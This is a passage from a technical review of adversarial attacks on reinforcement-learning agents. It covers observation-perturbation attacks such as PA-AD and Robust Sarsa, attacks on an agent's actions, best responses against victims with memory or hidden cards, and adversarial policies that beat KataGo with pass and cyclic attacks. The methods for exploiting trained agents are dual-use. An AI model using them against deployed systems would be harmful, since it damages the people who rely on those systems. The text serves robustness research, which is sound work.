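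| Branch | Value according to the critic | Value if the attack continues |
|---|---|---|
| left | $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$ | $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1$ |
| right | $0.9 \times 6 + 0.1 \times 5 = 5.9$ | $0.1 \times 6 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.1$ |

An attacker that trusts the critic steers the victim away from the left branch, because the critic values that branch at 9 and the other at 5.9. The victim then goes left with probability 0.1 and earns $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 5.1 = 4.69$. The best attack steers the victim into the left branch, where the attacker can do the most damage, and the victim earns $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 5.1 = 1.41$. If the attacker left the first choice alone and attacked only the second, the victim would earn 3.05, which is still less than it earns when the attacker trusts the critic.

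The critic-based attack still reduces what the victim earns, which is 7.45 without any attack. This holds in general if the critic is exact and the attacker is also allowed to show the victim the true observation. The victim's critic gives the expected return when the attacker never interferes. Choosing the most harmful observation under that critic is one round of policy iteration, a method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. An attacker that recomputed the critic with its attack in place and then chose again would find the best attack in this game on the second round.

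Sun and colleagues also construct counterexamples for three other shortcuts that treat each step separately: making the victim's best action less likely, making its worst action more likely, and changing its action probabilities as much as possible.

Real critics have further faults. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper lists several:

- A badly trained critic points the attacker in the wrong direction.
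- The victim doesn't use its critic after training, so an attacker may be unable to get hold of it.
- PPO learns only a state value $V(s)$. An attacker that minimises $V(\hat s)$ finds an observation of a bad situation, which need not lead to a bad action in the true one.

They also found that an earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues mistakenly evaluated the action in the false state instead of the true one. Correcting this made the attack more successful.

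Critic-based attacks have backfired in experiments. In the 2021 paper, a victim trained to resist false observations scored 4,487 on the walking task Walker2d without an attack and 4,875 under a critic-based attack. An attack that correctly used an exact critic could raise the victim's score only by chance.

Because the victim's policy is fixed, an attacker without the original critic can learn $Q_\nu$ by watching the victim play. Zhang and colleagues do this in an attack they call Robust Sarsa, after a standard method for learning the value of the policy currently in use. They also penalise sharp changes in the new critic's value when the action changes slightly. Like the original, the new critic estimates value as if the attack stopped after one step.

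### Learning to plan the attack

An attacker that learns its own Q-function or policy avoids this short-sightedness. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper is a neural network trained with PPO. It receives the true state and outputs a change to every number in it. The program limits this change to the permitted size, passes the false observation to the victim, and gives the attacker the negative of the victim's reward as its own reward.

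With this method, the attacker must read the true state and the victim's reward and change what the victim sees, but it does not need the victim's weights or critic.

The main difficulty is that the attacker has to output a whole observation. This is manageable for a robot with 17 sensor readings. When the victim plays Atari games, however, each observation is a stack of images, and the attacker has to learn a useful change to every pixel. According to Sun and colleagues, Russo and Proutiere reduced the images to a few features before training the attacker. Sun and colleagues object that finding good features takes expert knowledge.

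Their own method, PA-AD, splits the attacker into two parts. The "director", which learns by reinforcement learning, decides how the victim's action probabilities should shift. The "actor", which does not learn, searches for an observation that produces the shift. With 18 possible actions, the director outputs only 18 numbers, which add up to zero because any probability one action gains must come from the others.

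If the director asks for a direction $d$, the actor should find the observation in $B(s)$ that moves the victim's probabilities as far as possible in exactly that direction. In practice it looks for a large value of

$$\lVert \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid \hat s) - \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s) \rVert + \lambda\,\cos\!\left(\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid \hat s) - \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s),\; d\right),$$

where the first term rewards a large shift and the cosine rewards a shift in the right direction. It takes a single step along the gradient. For a victim that always plays its most probable action, the director simply names the action it wants. If the actions are continuous, the actor makes the victim's action as close as possible to the one the director names.

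Sun and colleagues prove that this division of labour still allows the best attack. With later values held fixed, the victim's expected return in a state is a weighted average over its actions, so it is linear in their probabilities. If a shift in one direction harms the victim, a larger shift in that direction harms it more, so the director never needs less than the largest possible shift in its chosen direction. The proof assumes that the actor solves its search exactly and the director finds its optimal policy, and neither is certain with neural networks.

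The actor needs the victim's network to compute gradients, so Sun and colleagues call PA-AD a white-box attack and the 2021 attacker a black-box one. Neither requires the environment's transition probabilities.

The two papers tested attacks on the same four simulated robots, with the same budgets. The table gives the victim's average score over 50 episodes. The critic column comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, and the other columns come from Sun and colleagues' paper.

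| Task | No attack | Critic | Largest change in action | Robust Sarsa | Trained attacker (2021) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Both trained attackers do more damage than the three shortcuts in every task. The negative scores mean the victim ran in the wrong direction, whereas the strongest shortcut only slowed it nearly to a stop. Planning ahead may explain the difference, because it can keep the victim moving the wrong way for many steps. But the comparison does not isolate planning, because Robust Sarsa also depends on how well it learns its critic.

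PA-AD beats the 2021 attacker in three tasks but loses in HalfCheetah, so the paper's claim that it "universally outperforms" earlier attacks is too strong. The PA-AD figures also come from the strongest of 50 trained attackers. A search over 216 training settings in Walker2d is a better guide to reliability: about a fifth of the PA-AD settings brought the victim's score below 2,000, compared with only one setting of the 2021 method.

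On Atari games, PA-AD left the victim with the lowest average score in all 13 comparisons, across two kinds of victim. In Pong, it reduced one victim's score from 21, the highest possible, to −21, the lowest. With the same number of training steps, the 2021 method reduced it only to 20. This supports Sun and colleagues' argument about the size of the attacker's problem, though longer training might have narrowed the gap.

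The budgets in these games were tiny. In the Pong attack, no pixel changed by more than 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart, so the attacker could not make such small changes by altering the picture on a screen or in a file. It must be able to write directly into the network's input.

PA-AD also lowered earlier estimates of how robust some victims were. One Ant victim, which had trained in alternation with a learned attacker, scored 3,765 against the 2021 attack and 220 against PA-AD. As with exploitability, a better attacker may lower the score further.

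### Altered actions

An attacker can also change the victim's actions rather than its observations. Faulty motors and outside forces have similar effects, so engineers have reason to study the worst case even without a malicious attacker. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that Tessler and others introduced in 2019. In the probabilistic version, the attacker's action replaces the victim's with a fixed probability $\kappa$. In the noisy version, the environment receives a blend of the two actions.

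With a fixed victim, the attacker's Q-function in the probabilistic version is

$$Q_\alpha^*(s,a) = -\left[(1-\kappa)\sum_b \pi_\nu(b \mid s)\,Q_\nu^{\min}(s,b) + \kappa\,Q_\nu^{\min}(s,a)\right],$$

where $Q_\nu^{\min}$ now assumes that this kind of attack continues. The first term doesn't depend on $a$, so the attacker should always choose the action with the lowest $Q_\nu^{\min}(s,a)$. The victim's probabilities in the current state have no effect on that choice, although its probabilities in later states do, through $Q_\nu^{\min}$.

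The ordinary critic also misleads this attacker. In the game with two branches, let $\kappa = 0.5$. Under continued attack, the left branch is worth $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 0 = 4.5$ and the right branch $0.5 \times 5.9 + 0.5 \times 5 = 5.45$, so the attacker should force the victim left. The victim then earns about 4.74. An attacker that follows the critic instead forces the victim right, and the victim earns about 5.21.

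Nie and colleagues study a third model, in which the attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the victim's action $b$, with no component of $\delta$ larger than $\varepsilon$. The attacker chooses $\delta$ after seeing the state but before the victim draws its action. Both players see the true state, so this is an ordinary Markov game. For a fixed victim, the attacker's transition probabilities are the average of $T(s' \mid s, b+\delta)$ over $b$.

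Nie and colleagues estimate the worst case without training an attacker at all. Their "optimal adversary-aware" Bellman operator updates the victim's Q-function directly:

$$(\mathcal{T}q)(s,b) = R_\nu(s,b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\,\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{b' \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s')}\,q(s', b'+\delta)\right].$$

Here $b$ is the action the world receives now, and the attack begins at the next step. The attacker chooses before it knows the victim's action, so the minimum lies outside the average over $b'$, as the maximum does in the joint-action equation.

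The operator is a $\gamma$-contraction, so applying it repeatedly converges to $Q_\nu^{\min}$ for this attack. The minimum replaces the attacker's policy, so there is no such policy to store or train. The neural-network version samples recorded steps from the victim's ordinary play. For each next state, it finds the most harmful $\delta$ by gradient descent on the current critic and uses the resulting value as the training target. The victim never has to play under attack, which avoids the extra games needed to train an attacker.

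The result depends on how accurate the critic is for actions that the victim rarely takes. If the critic wrongly assigns a low value to some nearby action, the minimum will tend to pick that action, and the estimate will be too pessimistic. If gradient descent misses the most harmful $\delta$, the estimate will be too optimistic. A score measured under a real attack avoids both problems because it reflects harm the attacker actually did, though it still has sampling error. Someone with the worst-case critic can measure such a score by applying the most harmful $\delta$ at each step and recording the victim's reward.

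Nie and colleagues also prove that alternating between this evaluation and improving the victim's policy converges to an optimal policy. The three-state game showed that no such result can hold in general for false observations. When an attacker alters the victim's actions, the victim still knows which state it is in, so it can choose the safest action there without giving up value in other states.

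## Victims with memory and games with hidden information

In the attacks described so far, the attacker faced an MDP because the victim's policy was fixed and its action probabilities depended only on a state the attacker could see. A victim's action probabilities may also depend on something hidden from the attacker, such as the victim's memory of earlier play or the cards in its hand. The victim's policy is still fixed in that case, but the formulas for $T_\alpha$ and $Q(s,a)$ no longer apply without changes.

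### Adding the victim's memory to the state

Let $h$ be the contents of the victim's memory. In state $s$ the victim draws its action $b$ with probability $\pi_\nu(b \mid s,h)$ and then updates its memory by a fixed rule, $h' = f(h,s,a,b)$. The pair $(s,h)$ contains everything that affects the future, so the attacker faces an ordinary MDP whose states are such pairs:

$$T_\alpha(s',h' \mid s,h,a) = \sum_{b\,:\,f(h,s,a,b)=h'} \pi_\nu(b \mid s,h)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b),$$

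$$Q^*(s,h,a) = r_\alpha(s,h,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',h'} T_\alpha(s',h' \mid s,h,a)\,\max_{a'} Q^*(s',h',a').$$

An attacker that sees $s$ but not $h$ faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The chance of reaching $s'$ depends on how likely each $h$ is, which depends on earlier events, including the attacker's own moves. $Q(s,a)$ therefore has no single correct value.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma is a small example. In each round, both players choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The victim plays tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the attacker's previous move. Its memory is that one move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the attacker's values are:

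| Attacker's last move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| C | $3 + 0.9 \times 30 = 30$ | $5 + 0.9 \times 27 = 29.3$ |
| D | $0 + 0.9 \times 30 = 27$ | $1 + 0.9 \times 27 = 25.3$ |

With the last move as the first argument, $Q(C,C) = 30$, $Q(C,D) = 29.3$, $Q(D,C) = 27$ and $Q(D,D) = 25.3$. The best response is to cooperate in every round, because a single defection gains 2 now but loses 3 in the next round, or 2.7 after discounting.

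If the attacker keeps no record of its last move, its table has just two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting, because the game itself has only one state. Defecting is worth either 29.3 or 25.3, depending on the attacker's previous move, so the entry for defecting has no single correct value.

Q-learning still produces a value for each action. If the attacker cooperates with probability $p$ in each round while it learns, the victim also cooperates with probability $p$, and defecting earns $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$ on average. The entry for defecting settles around $10(1+4p)$, which is 48 for $p = 0.95$, 30 for $p = 0.5$ and 12 for $p = 0.05$. The entry for cooperating is lower by $1+p$ whatever $p$ is, so the attacker learns to defect. Against tit-for-tat, constant defection earns $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$ from the start of the game, less than half of what cooperation earns.

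An attacker without memory may also have no deterministic best response. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors victim always plays the move that beats the attacker's previous one. A memoryless attacker that always plays rock loses to paper in every round after the first, while one that plays each move with probability one third breaks even on average. An attacker that remembers its last move can predict the victim's move and win every round after the first.

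In both games the attacker can rebuild the victim's memory from its own. More generally, it can use the whole record of what it has seen and done as its state, which always restores the Markov property. When the victim is a chatbot, this record is the conversation so far. But the number of possible records grows quickly with the number of steps. The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes per round, so there are over a million possible records after ten rounds. In practice, an attacker keeps only the last few steps or uses a recurrent network, which learns what to remember.

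### The recurrent victims in the robot games

Ten of the eleven victims in the experiments by Gleave and colleagues were LSTMs, the recurrent networks mentioned earlier. The exception was the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the victim in the 86% result. For the other ten, the $s$ in the paper's $\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$ has to include the LSTM's memory, which the attacker doesn't observe.

The attacker doesn't observe all of the physical state either. Each robot senses the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, but only the positions of its opponent's joints. So even the attacker in the runner's game doesn't observe the runner's velocity, though it could estimate this from successive positions if it remembered them. The paper does not specify whether the attacker's network had a memory. *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a replication, gives pseudocode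 for the training set-up in which the attacker receives only its own observation and reward.

How could the attack work, then? Part of the answer lies in the training method. Ma and colleagues write the probability of an episode $\tau$ for an attacker that sees only an observation $o_t$ at each step as

$$P(\tau) = C(\tau)\prod_t \pi_\alpha(a_t \mid o_t),$$

where $C(\tau)$ collects all the factors that the attacker's policy doesn't control. Their victims have no memory, but giving the victims one would change only $C(\tau)$, so the earlier policy-gradient formula remains correct with $o_t$ in place of $s_t$. It leads towards a policy that is good among those that act on $o_t$ alone, which may be worse than a best response.

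This covers the gradient computed from complete returns, but PPO as Gleave and colleagues ran it also relies heavily on a learned value function. With their settings, the direct weight of a later reward shrinks by a factor of $0.99 \times 0.95$ per step, so a win 100 steps away enters the estimate with a direct weight of about 0.002. Nearly all the credit for that win has to pass through the value function. If the value function cannot depend on the victim's memory, it averages over the memories that the attacker's current play tends to produce, and some of the credit will go to the wrong actions.

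The attacks may also need little information. An attacker that lies on the ground or kneels in the ring gives the victim much the same observation at every step. The LSTM's memory may then stay within a narrow range, so averaging over it would do little harm. This is a guess, since these experiments didn't measure how much the victims' memories varied. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) instead studies attackers with access to the victim's latent state, which in a recurrent network could include $h$.

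The replication's results against LSTM victims are mixed. In Kick and Defend, the attack lowered one kicker's win rate from 58% to 38% and another's from 38% to 18%, but the third kicker won 33% of games against both the attack and normal opponents. In sumo between ants, the attack failed against all four victims. These results don't show whether memory protects a victim, because the memoryless runner plays a different game from all the others, and any difference in vulnerability could come from the game. Training two runners, one with an LSTM and one without, and attacking both would be a better test.

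### Hidden cards

In poker, the attacker faces a hidden state even if the victim's policy has no memory, because the victim's action depends on cards that only the victim can see. The attacker knows the rules and the deck, but to choose an action it must also estimate which cards the victim probably holds, using the victim's play as evidence.

Let $x$ be the victim's hidden cards and $I$ everything the attacker knows, namely its own cards and the play so far. Timbers and colleagues call $I$ an information state, since it groups together all the courses of the game that the attacker cannot tell apart. If the victim has taken actions $b_1, \dots, b_n$, Bayes' rule gives

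$$P(x \mid I) = \frac{P(x)\,\prod_k \pi_\nu(b_k \mid x, m_k)}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,\prod_k \pi_\nu(b_k \mid x', m_k)},$$

where $P(x)$ is the chance of $x$ given the attacker's own cards and $m_k$ is the public play before action $b_k$. The attacker's own action probabilities cancel because it chose its actions without seeing $x$.

A simple card game uses a deck with one jack, one queen and one king. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives a card, and the higher card wins. The attacker holds the queen, so the victim has the jack or the king with equal probability. The victim bets one more chip. The attacker can fold, or it can call by adding one chip. Counting from this moment, folding is worth 0, while calling wins 3 chips against the jack and loses 1 against the king.

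The victim always bets with the king, and it bluffs with the jack with probability $q$. After a bet, the chance that it holds the jack is $q/(1+q)$, and calling is worth

$$\frac{3q - 1}{1+q}.$$

- If $q = 0.6$, the chance of a jack is 0.375 and calling is worth 0.5 chips.
- If $q = 0.1$, the chance of a jack is about 0.09 and calling is worth −0.64 chips.

Calling breaks even at $q = 1/3$, so the attacker should call the first victim and fold to the second, even though the cards and the bet are the same. An attacker that ignored the bet and kept the original probability of one half would value calling at 1 chip and call both victims.

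An attacker that knows the rules of poker perfectly therefore still needs $\pi_\nu$ to plan. It needs $\pi_\nu$ to predict the victim's replies, as in Go, and also to work out how likely each possible current state is.

The attacker must also choose one action for the whole information state. If it planned separately for each card, it would call against the jack and fold against the king, and would value the position against the first victim at $0.375 \times 3 = 1.125$ chips instead of 0.5. No attacker can earn that much without seeing the victim's card. For this reason, when Timbers and colleagues search for an approximate best response, their search chooses actions by information state. It samples hidden cards from the exact probabilities above.

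Hidden information alone does not make the attacker's Q-function ambiguous. If $I$ includes everything the attacker has seen and done, a condition game theorists call perfect recall, the probabilities $P(x \mid I)$ depend on the victim's policy but not on the attacker's. $Q(I,a)$ then has one correct value, which an attacker that doesn't know $\pi_\nu$ can estimate by playing. In the example, it would call many bets while holding the queen and average the results. The forgetful attacker in the prisoner's dilemma had no single correct value to estimate because it had discarded its own last move.

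Perfect recall doesn't make the calculation feasible. Timbers and colleagues limit themselves to games in which the possible hidden states fit in a computer's memory. In Texas hold'em, an attacker that has seen only its own two cards has to consider 1,225 possible hands for its opponent. An LSTM's memory, however, holds a long list of numbers, and there are too many possible lists to enumerate.

### How hard it is to compute a best response

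There are exact results on this question, mostly for repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. They concern how long it takes to compute a best response when the attacker has a full description of the victim, or of the victims it might be facing. Computer scientists count a problem as tractable if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the description.

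The simplest victims with memory are finite automata, which have a fixed number of memory states. Tit-for-tat, for example, has two. Gilboa (1988), in *The Complexity of Computing Best-Response Automata in Repeated Games*, showed that computing a best response to known automata takes polynomial time if the number of players is fixed, but is "difficult" otherwise. The pairs $(s,h)$ suggest why. One opponent with $k$ memory states gives an MDP with $k$ states, which is easy to solve, but ten opponents with ten memory states each have ten billion combinations of memory states.

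*The complexity of computing a best response automaton in repeated games* (Ben-Porath, 1990) studies an attacker who faces a single opponent but doesn't know which of several automata it is. The attacker then can't find a best response in polynomial time, or even check whether a given automaton is one. (Results of this kind usually assume that P ≠ NP, which is widely believed but unproven.) Both problems become polynomial again if the attacker knows in advance how many automata are possible. A plausible reason is that the attacker has to track the memory state each candidate would be in, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

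Ben-Porath's attacker faces a POMDP in which the hidden part is the automaton's identity, so solving POMDPs in general is at least as hard as solving the attacker's problem. In 1987, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved the stronger result that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-hard, even over a limited number of steps. This means it is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

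If the victim can be any computer program, an attacker may be unable to compute a best response. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in many discounted repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some programs have a best response but no program can play it. If the victim is a finite automaton, some automaton is always a best response, and a program can find it.

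The construction uses an unsolvable problem. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) describe the general technique in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games*. Roughly, the victim treats the attacker's moves as predictions of whether particular programs will stop with the output 0 or with some other output, and it runs those programs for a few more steps each round. When one of them stops and proves an earlier prediction wrong, the victim punishes the attacker. To avoid punishment forever, the attacker must predict correctly for every program that eventually stops, which no algorithm can do.

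Discounting limits how much this matters. In the prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after round 66 is worth less than 0.05 in total. An attacker with a copy of the victim's program could therefore compute a response within 0.05 of the best by trying all sequences of 66 moves, but there are about $7 \times 10^{19}$ of them, so the method is impractical. If players care only about their long-run average payoff, early rounds don't count, so cutting the game short doesn't help. Dargaj and Simonsen report that Fortnow and Whang found a fast program for the repeated prisoner's dilemma against which no program can play even a nearly best response by this measure.

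A trained network on a real computer stores a finite number of bits, so it is a finite automaton with some randomness in its actions, and the result on uncomputable best responses does not apply to it. Gilboa's positive result does not help much either, because a memory of 64 32-bit numbers has up to $2^{2048}$ states, and a running time polynomial in that number is still infeasible. However, these theorems concern exact best responses in the worst case, and an attacker usually needs only a policy that wins.

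### Attackers with a partial view

Ma and colleagues tested attackers that see only part of the game. The victims are teams of predators in two simple two-dimensional games, and the attacker controls the prey they chase. The victims see the full state and have no memory. The prey may lose sight of predators at random, beyond a certain distance, or in a forest.

The method, SUB-PLAY, gives each prey a separate policy for each number of predators it might see. With three predators, each prey has four policies, for zero, one, two and three visible predators, and switches between them as predators appear and disappear. SUB-PLAY doesn't try to infer where the hidden predators are. Ma and colleagues argue that one published way of inferring unseen agents requires knowing the victim's policy, which a black-box attacker doesn't know.

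Some of these situations are rare. In one setting, the prey saw all three predators 65% of the time and none of them 4% of the time, so the policy for seeing none had little data. SUB-PLAY therefore copies recorded steps between the policies' data sets, with more copied to policies that have little data and more copied between situations with similar numbers of visible predators. It also tests each policy during training and keeps the best version.

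Ma and colleagues compare SUB-PLAY with the ordinary attack, which trains a single policy against the frozen victims. Depending on the kind of restriction, SUB-PLAY reduced the victims' performance to between 52% and 59% of their level against a baseline prey that moves at a fixed speed and changes direction after collisions. By the paper's measure, this reduction was 27% to 50% larger than with the ordinary attack.

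An experiment with two prey and three predators shows which parts of the method matter. When each predator was hidden with probability 0.25, the victims caught the prey in 78% of episodes under the ordinary attack. Splitting the policy without sharing data raised this rate to 83% and also made the attack worse in the other four settings tested. Splitting the policy and sharing data lowered the rate to 62%, and keeping the best versions lowered it further to 58%.

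Keeping the best version could help any attacker, but this comparison doesn't include an ordinary attack with that step. The closest available test is another experiment, which varied the number of policies in SUB-PLAY. The catch rate averaged 74% over four viewing distances with one policy, and fell to 64%, 61% and 59% with two, three and four. So the split seems to help once the policies share data, although training with four policies took more than twice as long as with one.

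The attack still worked when the prey could not see the predators. With one of the two learning algorithms, the catch rate was 63% when the prey had a full view and 64% when they had none. With the other, the rates were 49% and 54%. In recordings, the prey, which are faster than the predators, rush to the edge of the map and stay there, dodging when necessary. Much of this behavior requires little knowledge of where the predators are, which helps to explain the result.

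Hiding each predator a quarter of the time even improved the attack, from 63% to 58% with the first algorithm. Extra information can't lower the best result an attacker can achieve, because the attacker can ignore it. The difference must therefore come from training or chance. Ma and colleagues suggest the simpler input made learning easier.

These two games are therefore a weak test of how much a partial view hurts an attacker. Poker would be a stronger test, because a player who ignores the opponent's bets will call a victim that rarely bluffs as readily as one that bluffs often.

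## Searching ahead with a copy of the victim

Most of the attackers so far choose their actions without looking ahead. A network receives the current state and outputs an action, and any knowledge of how the victim will reply is implicit in the network's weights. Programs that play Go or chess also search, examining possible continuations before each move, so they have to predict the opponent's replies. An attacker that can run a copy of the victim can use the copy's replies as its predictions.

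A fixed opponent also makes the search simpler. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) explains this for games with hidden information, such as poker. If the opponent's strategy is fixed everywhere, the searcher can find a best response in a single backward pass over the look-ahead tree, averaging over actions at the opponent's decisions and taking the maximum at its own. The tree is also smaller, because a poker player needs to consider only the hands the opponent might hold, not all possible hands for both players.

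In Go, even a short look-ahead tree is too large for a full pass, so programs sample parts of it.

### How an ordinary search predicts the opponent

The usual sampling method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe the version in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program when they attacked it, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The search builds a tree of positions, starting from the current one. Each "visit" walks down from the top of the tree until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, and adds it. A neural network guides the walk with two outputs. The value output estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the policy output gives a probability for each possible move.

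Let $x$ be a position in the tree and $y$ a position one move later. $N(x)$ is the number of nodes in the part of the tree that starts at $x$, $\bar V(y)$ is the average value estimate over all nodes from $y$ downwards, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the policy output's probability for the move to $y$. The walk continues to

$$\text{searcher to move:}\quad \arg\max_y\left[\bar V(y) + C\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(y)}\right],$$

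$$\text{opponent to move:}\quad \arg\min_y\left[\bar V(y) - C\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)-1}}{1+N(y)}\right].$$

All values are from the searcher's point of view. The term with the constant $C$ directs visits to moves that the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as a move receives more visits. After the last visit, the program picks its move at random, favoring moves with more nodes below them.

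The two rules mirror each other. The search assumes that the opponent wants the worst outcome for the searcher, and it uses the searcher's own network to estimate which replies are likely. This suits self-play, where the opponent is the same program. With enough visits, most walks go through the reply that the search rates as strongest for the opponent, so $\bar V$ approaches a minimax value. As in the two-state game, an attacker that plans with minimax values ignores the weaknesses of its particular victim.

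### Drawing the victim's moves from its own policy

Wang and colleagues call their modified search adversarial MCTS, or A-MCTS. Its selection rules are

$$\text{attacker to move:}\quad \arg\max_y\left[\bar V_w(y) + C\,P(y \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_w(x)-1}}{1+N_w(y)}\right],$$

$$\text{victim to move:}\quad y \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid x).$$

At the victim's turn, the search no longer looks for the worst reply. It draws a reply from the victim's policy.

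The subscript $w$ means that nodes are weighted. Finished games and positions where the attacker is to move have weight 1. Unfinished positions where the victim is to move have weight 0, so they count towards neither $N_w$ nor the average $\bar V_w$. The likely reason is that the attacker's network trains only on positions where the attacker is to move, so its value estimates for the victim's positions would be unreliable. Finished games need no estimate because their results are exact. Leaving out the victim's positions loses little, because the average still includes the attacker's positions that follow the victim's replies.

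An invented example shows the difference between the two searches. The attacker can play a quiet move and win 30% of the time, or it can set a trap. The trap wins 95% of the time if the victim blunders and 5% of the time if it answers correctly. The victim's policy network blunders with probability 0.9.

An ordinary search that evaluates these positions correctly soon concentrates its visits on the correct reply. Its value for the trap falls towards 0.05, so it chooses the quiet move. In A-MCTS, about 90 of every 100 visits to the trap pass through the blunder, so the average is about $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.86$, and the attacker sets the trap. Averaging over the sampled replies approximates the sum over $\pi_\nu$ in the attacker's Bellman equation.

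But suppose the real victim also searches before it moves, which reduces the probability of a blunder to 0.1. The trap is then worth only 0.14. An attacker that still samples from the policy network values the trap at 0.86 and sets it, although the quiet move would be better.

### Four ways to predict the victim

The variants of A-MCTS differ in how they produce the victim's move:

| Variant | Source of the victim's move | Cost | Error |
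|---|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S (sample) | the victim's policy network | one network evaluation per predicted move | ignores the victim's search |
| A-MCTS-S++ | the same network, averaged over board symmetries | up to 8 times as much for the predictions | ignores the victim's search |
| A-MCTS-R (recursive) | a new run of the victim's search | multiplied by the victim's number of visits | none, if the settings match the victim's |
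| A-MCTS-VM (victim model) | a network trained to predict the victim | as for S, plus training the predictor | whatever the predictor gets wrong |

The symmetries in S++ are the eight ways of rotating and reflecting a Go board. They don't affect the game, but a neural network's output can vary slightly between them. When KataGo plays without search, it averages its policy over several of these symmetries. S skips this step to save time.

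R predicts the victim's move probabilities exactly if it uses the same number of visits and settings as the victim. The victim's search is partly random, so the move it plays can still differ from the one the attacker sampled. The main problem is the amount of computation. If an attacker used 600 visits per move and fully simulated a victim that used a million, it would need up to 600 million simulated visits for each move.

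VM starts from a copy of the victim's network and continues training it on the victim's moves in games against the attacker. This could capture some of what the victim's search adds in the kinds of positions those games reach, with little more computation than S. Unlike S, though, it needs the victim's weights. A predictor with random initial weights would not, but Wang and colleagues expect it to need more than the tens of millions of steps that *Imitating Opponent to Win* used to imitate simulated robots. They tested the other three variants and left a learned model of the victim to future work.

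### Training against a frozen Go program

The attacker's training largely follows KataGo's own method. The policy output learns to reproduce the moves that the search selects, and the value output learns to predict the winner. KataGo trains by playing against itself, but Wang and colleagues had their attacker play against a frozen victim, a method they call victim-play. They trained the attacker only on data from its own turns. Training on the victim's turns as well would have taught it to imitate the victim.

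The value output is still trained to predict the winner of the game, but it now estimates the attacker's chance of winning against this victim. For a win-or-lose reward, this is the function $V^{\pi_\alpha}$.

The attacker's network starts with random weights, so at first it loses almost every game to a strong victim and learns little from the results. KataGo's method helps because the network also learns to predict details it can learn from lost games, such as which player ends up owning each point on the board.

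Training against a curriculum of increasingly strong victims also helps. KataGo's developers have published networks from its whole training history, so the attacker could start against an early network and move to a stronger one when it won more than half its games. One of the two attackers trained against six networks, all without search. The other went through 28 stages, starting against a small early network, working up to the strongest one, and then facing that network with increasing search, up to 131,072 visits per move. Once the victims began to search, the attacker needed a 75% win rate to advance.

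The induced MDP changes at each stage, so the attacker's value estimates from the previous stage are only a starting point. The attacker's network stayed small throughout, and evaluating it once takes about a fiftieth of the computation needed to evaluate the strongest victim's network once.

### The pass attack

A game of Go ends when both players pass in succession. Human players then agree which stones are dead (unable to escape capture) and remove them before counting. The Tromp-Taylor rules for computer Go omit this step, so a player gets no points for an empty area that borders enemy stones as well as their own, even if the enemy stones are dead.

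The pass attacker secures one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, which KataGo controls. KataGo passes without capturing the scattered stones. The attacker passes too, and wins on points.

With 600 visits per move, the attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest KataGo network playing without search. Without search, that network is about as strong as a weak professional. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, which is 0.13% of the estimated computation used to train the victim.

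The two players' value estimates differ sharply in these games. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move and predicted an average winning margin of 135 points, although it was one move away from losing by 86. The attacker's network predicted a 98.6% chance of winning, and the attacker won 98.8% of the games. The attacker's network is much smaller, but it had learned its values from games of this kind, whereas KataGo had learned from games against itself, in which such positions are probably rare.

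The attack exposes a real but narrow failure of KataGo under the rules in use. A human so far ahead could reasonably pass, but Wang and colleagues say they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules, among other variants. A crude script that plays random moves near the edge of the board also won 45% of its games when KataGo had black and didn't search. Most of the script's wins came from the bonus points that white gets for moving second, while the trained attacker often won by more than 50 points with either colour.

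### The cyclic attack

To rule out the pass attack, the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. A new attacker trained against the modified program found a different weakness.

The cyclic attacker sets up a small group of stones and gets KataGo to surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

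| KataGo's visits per move | Passing restricted? | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | yes | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | yes | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 | no | 97.3% | 1,000 |
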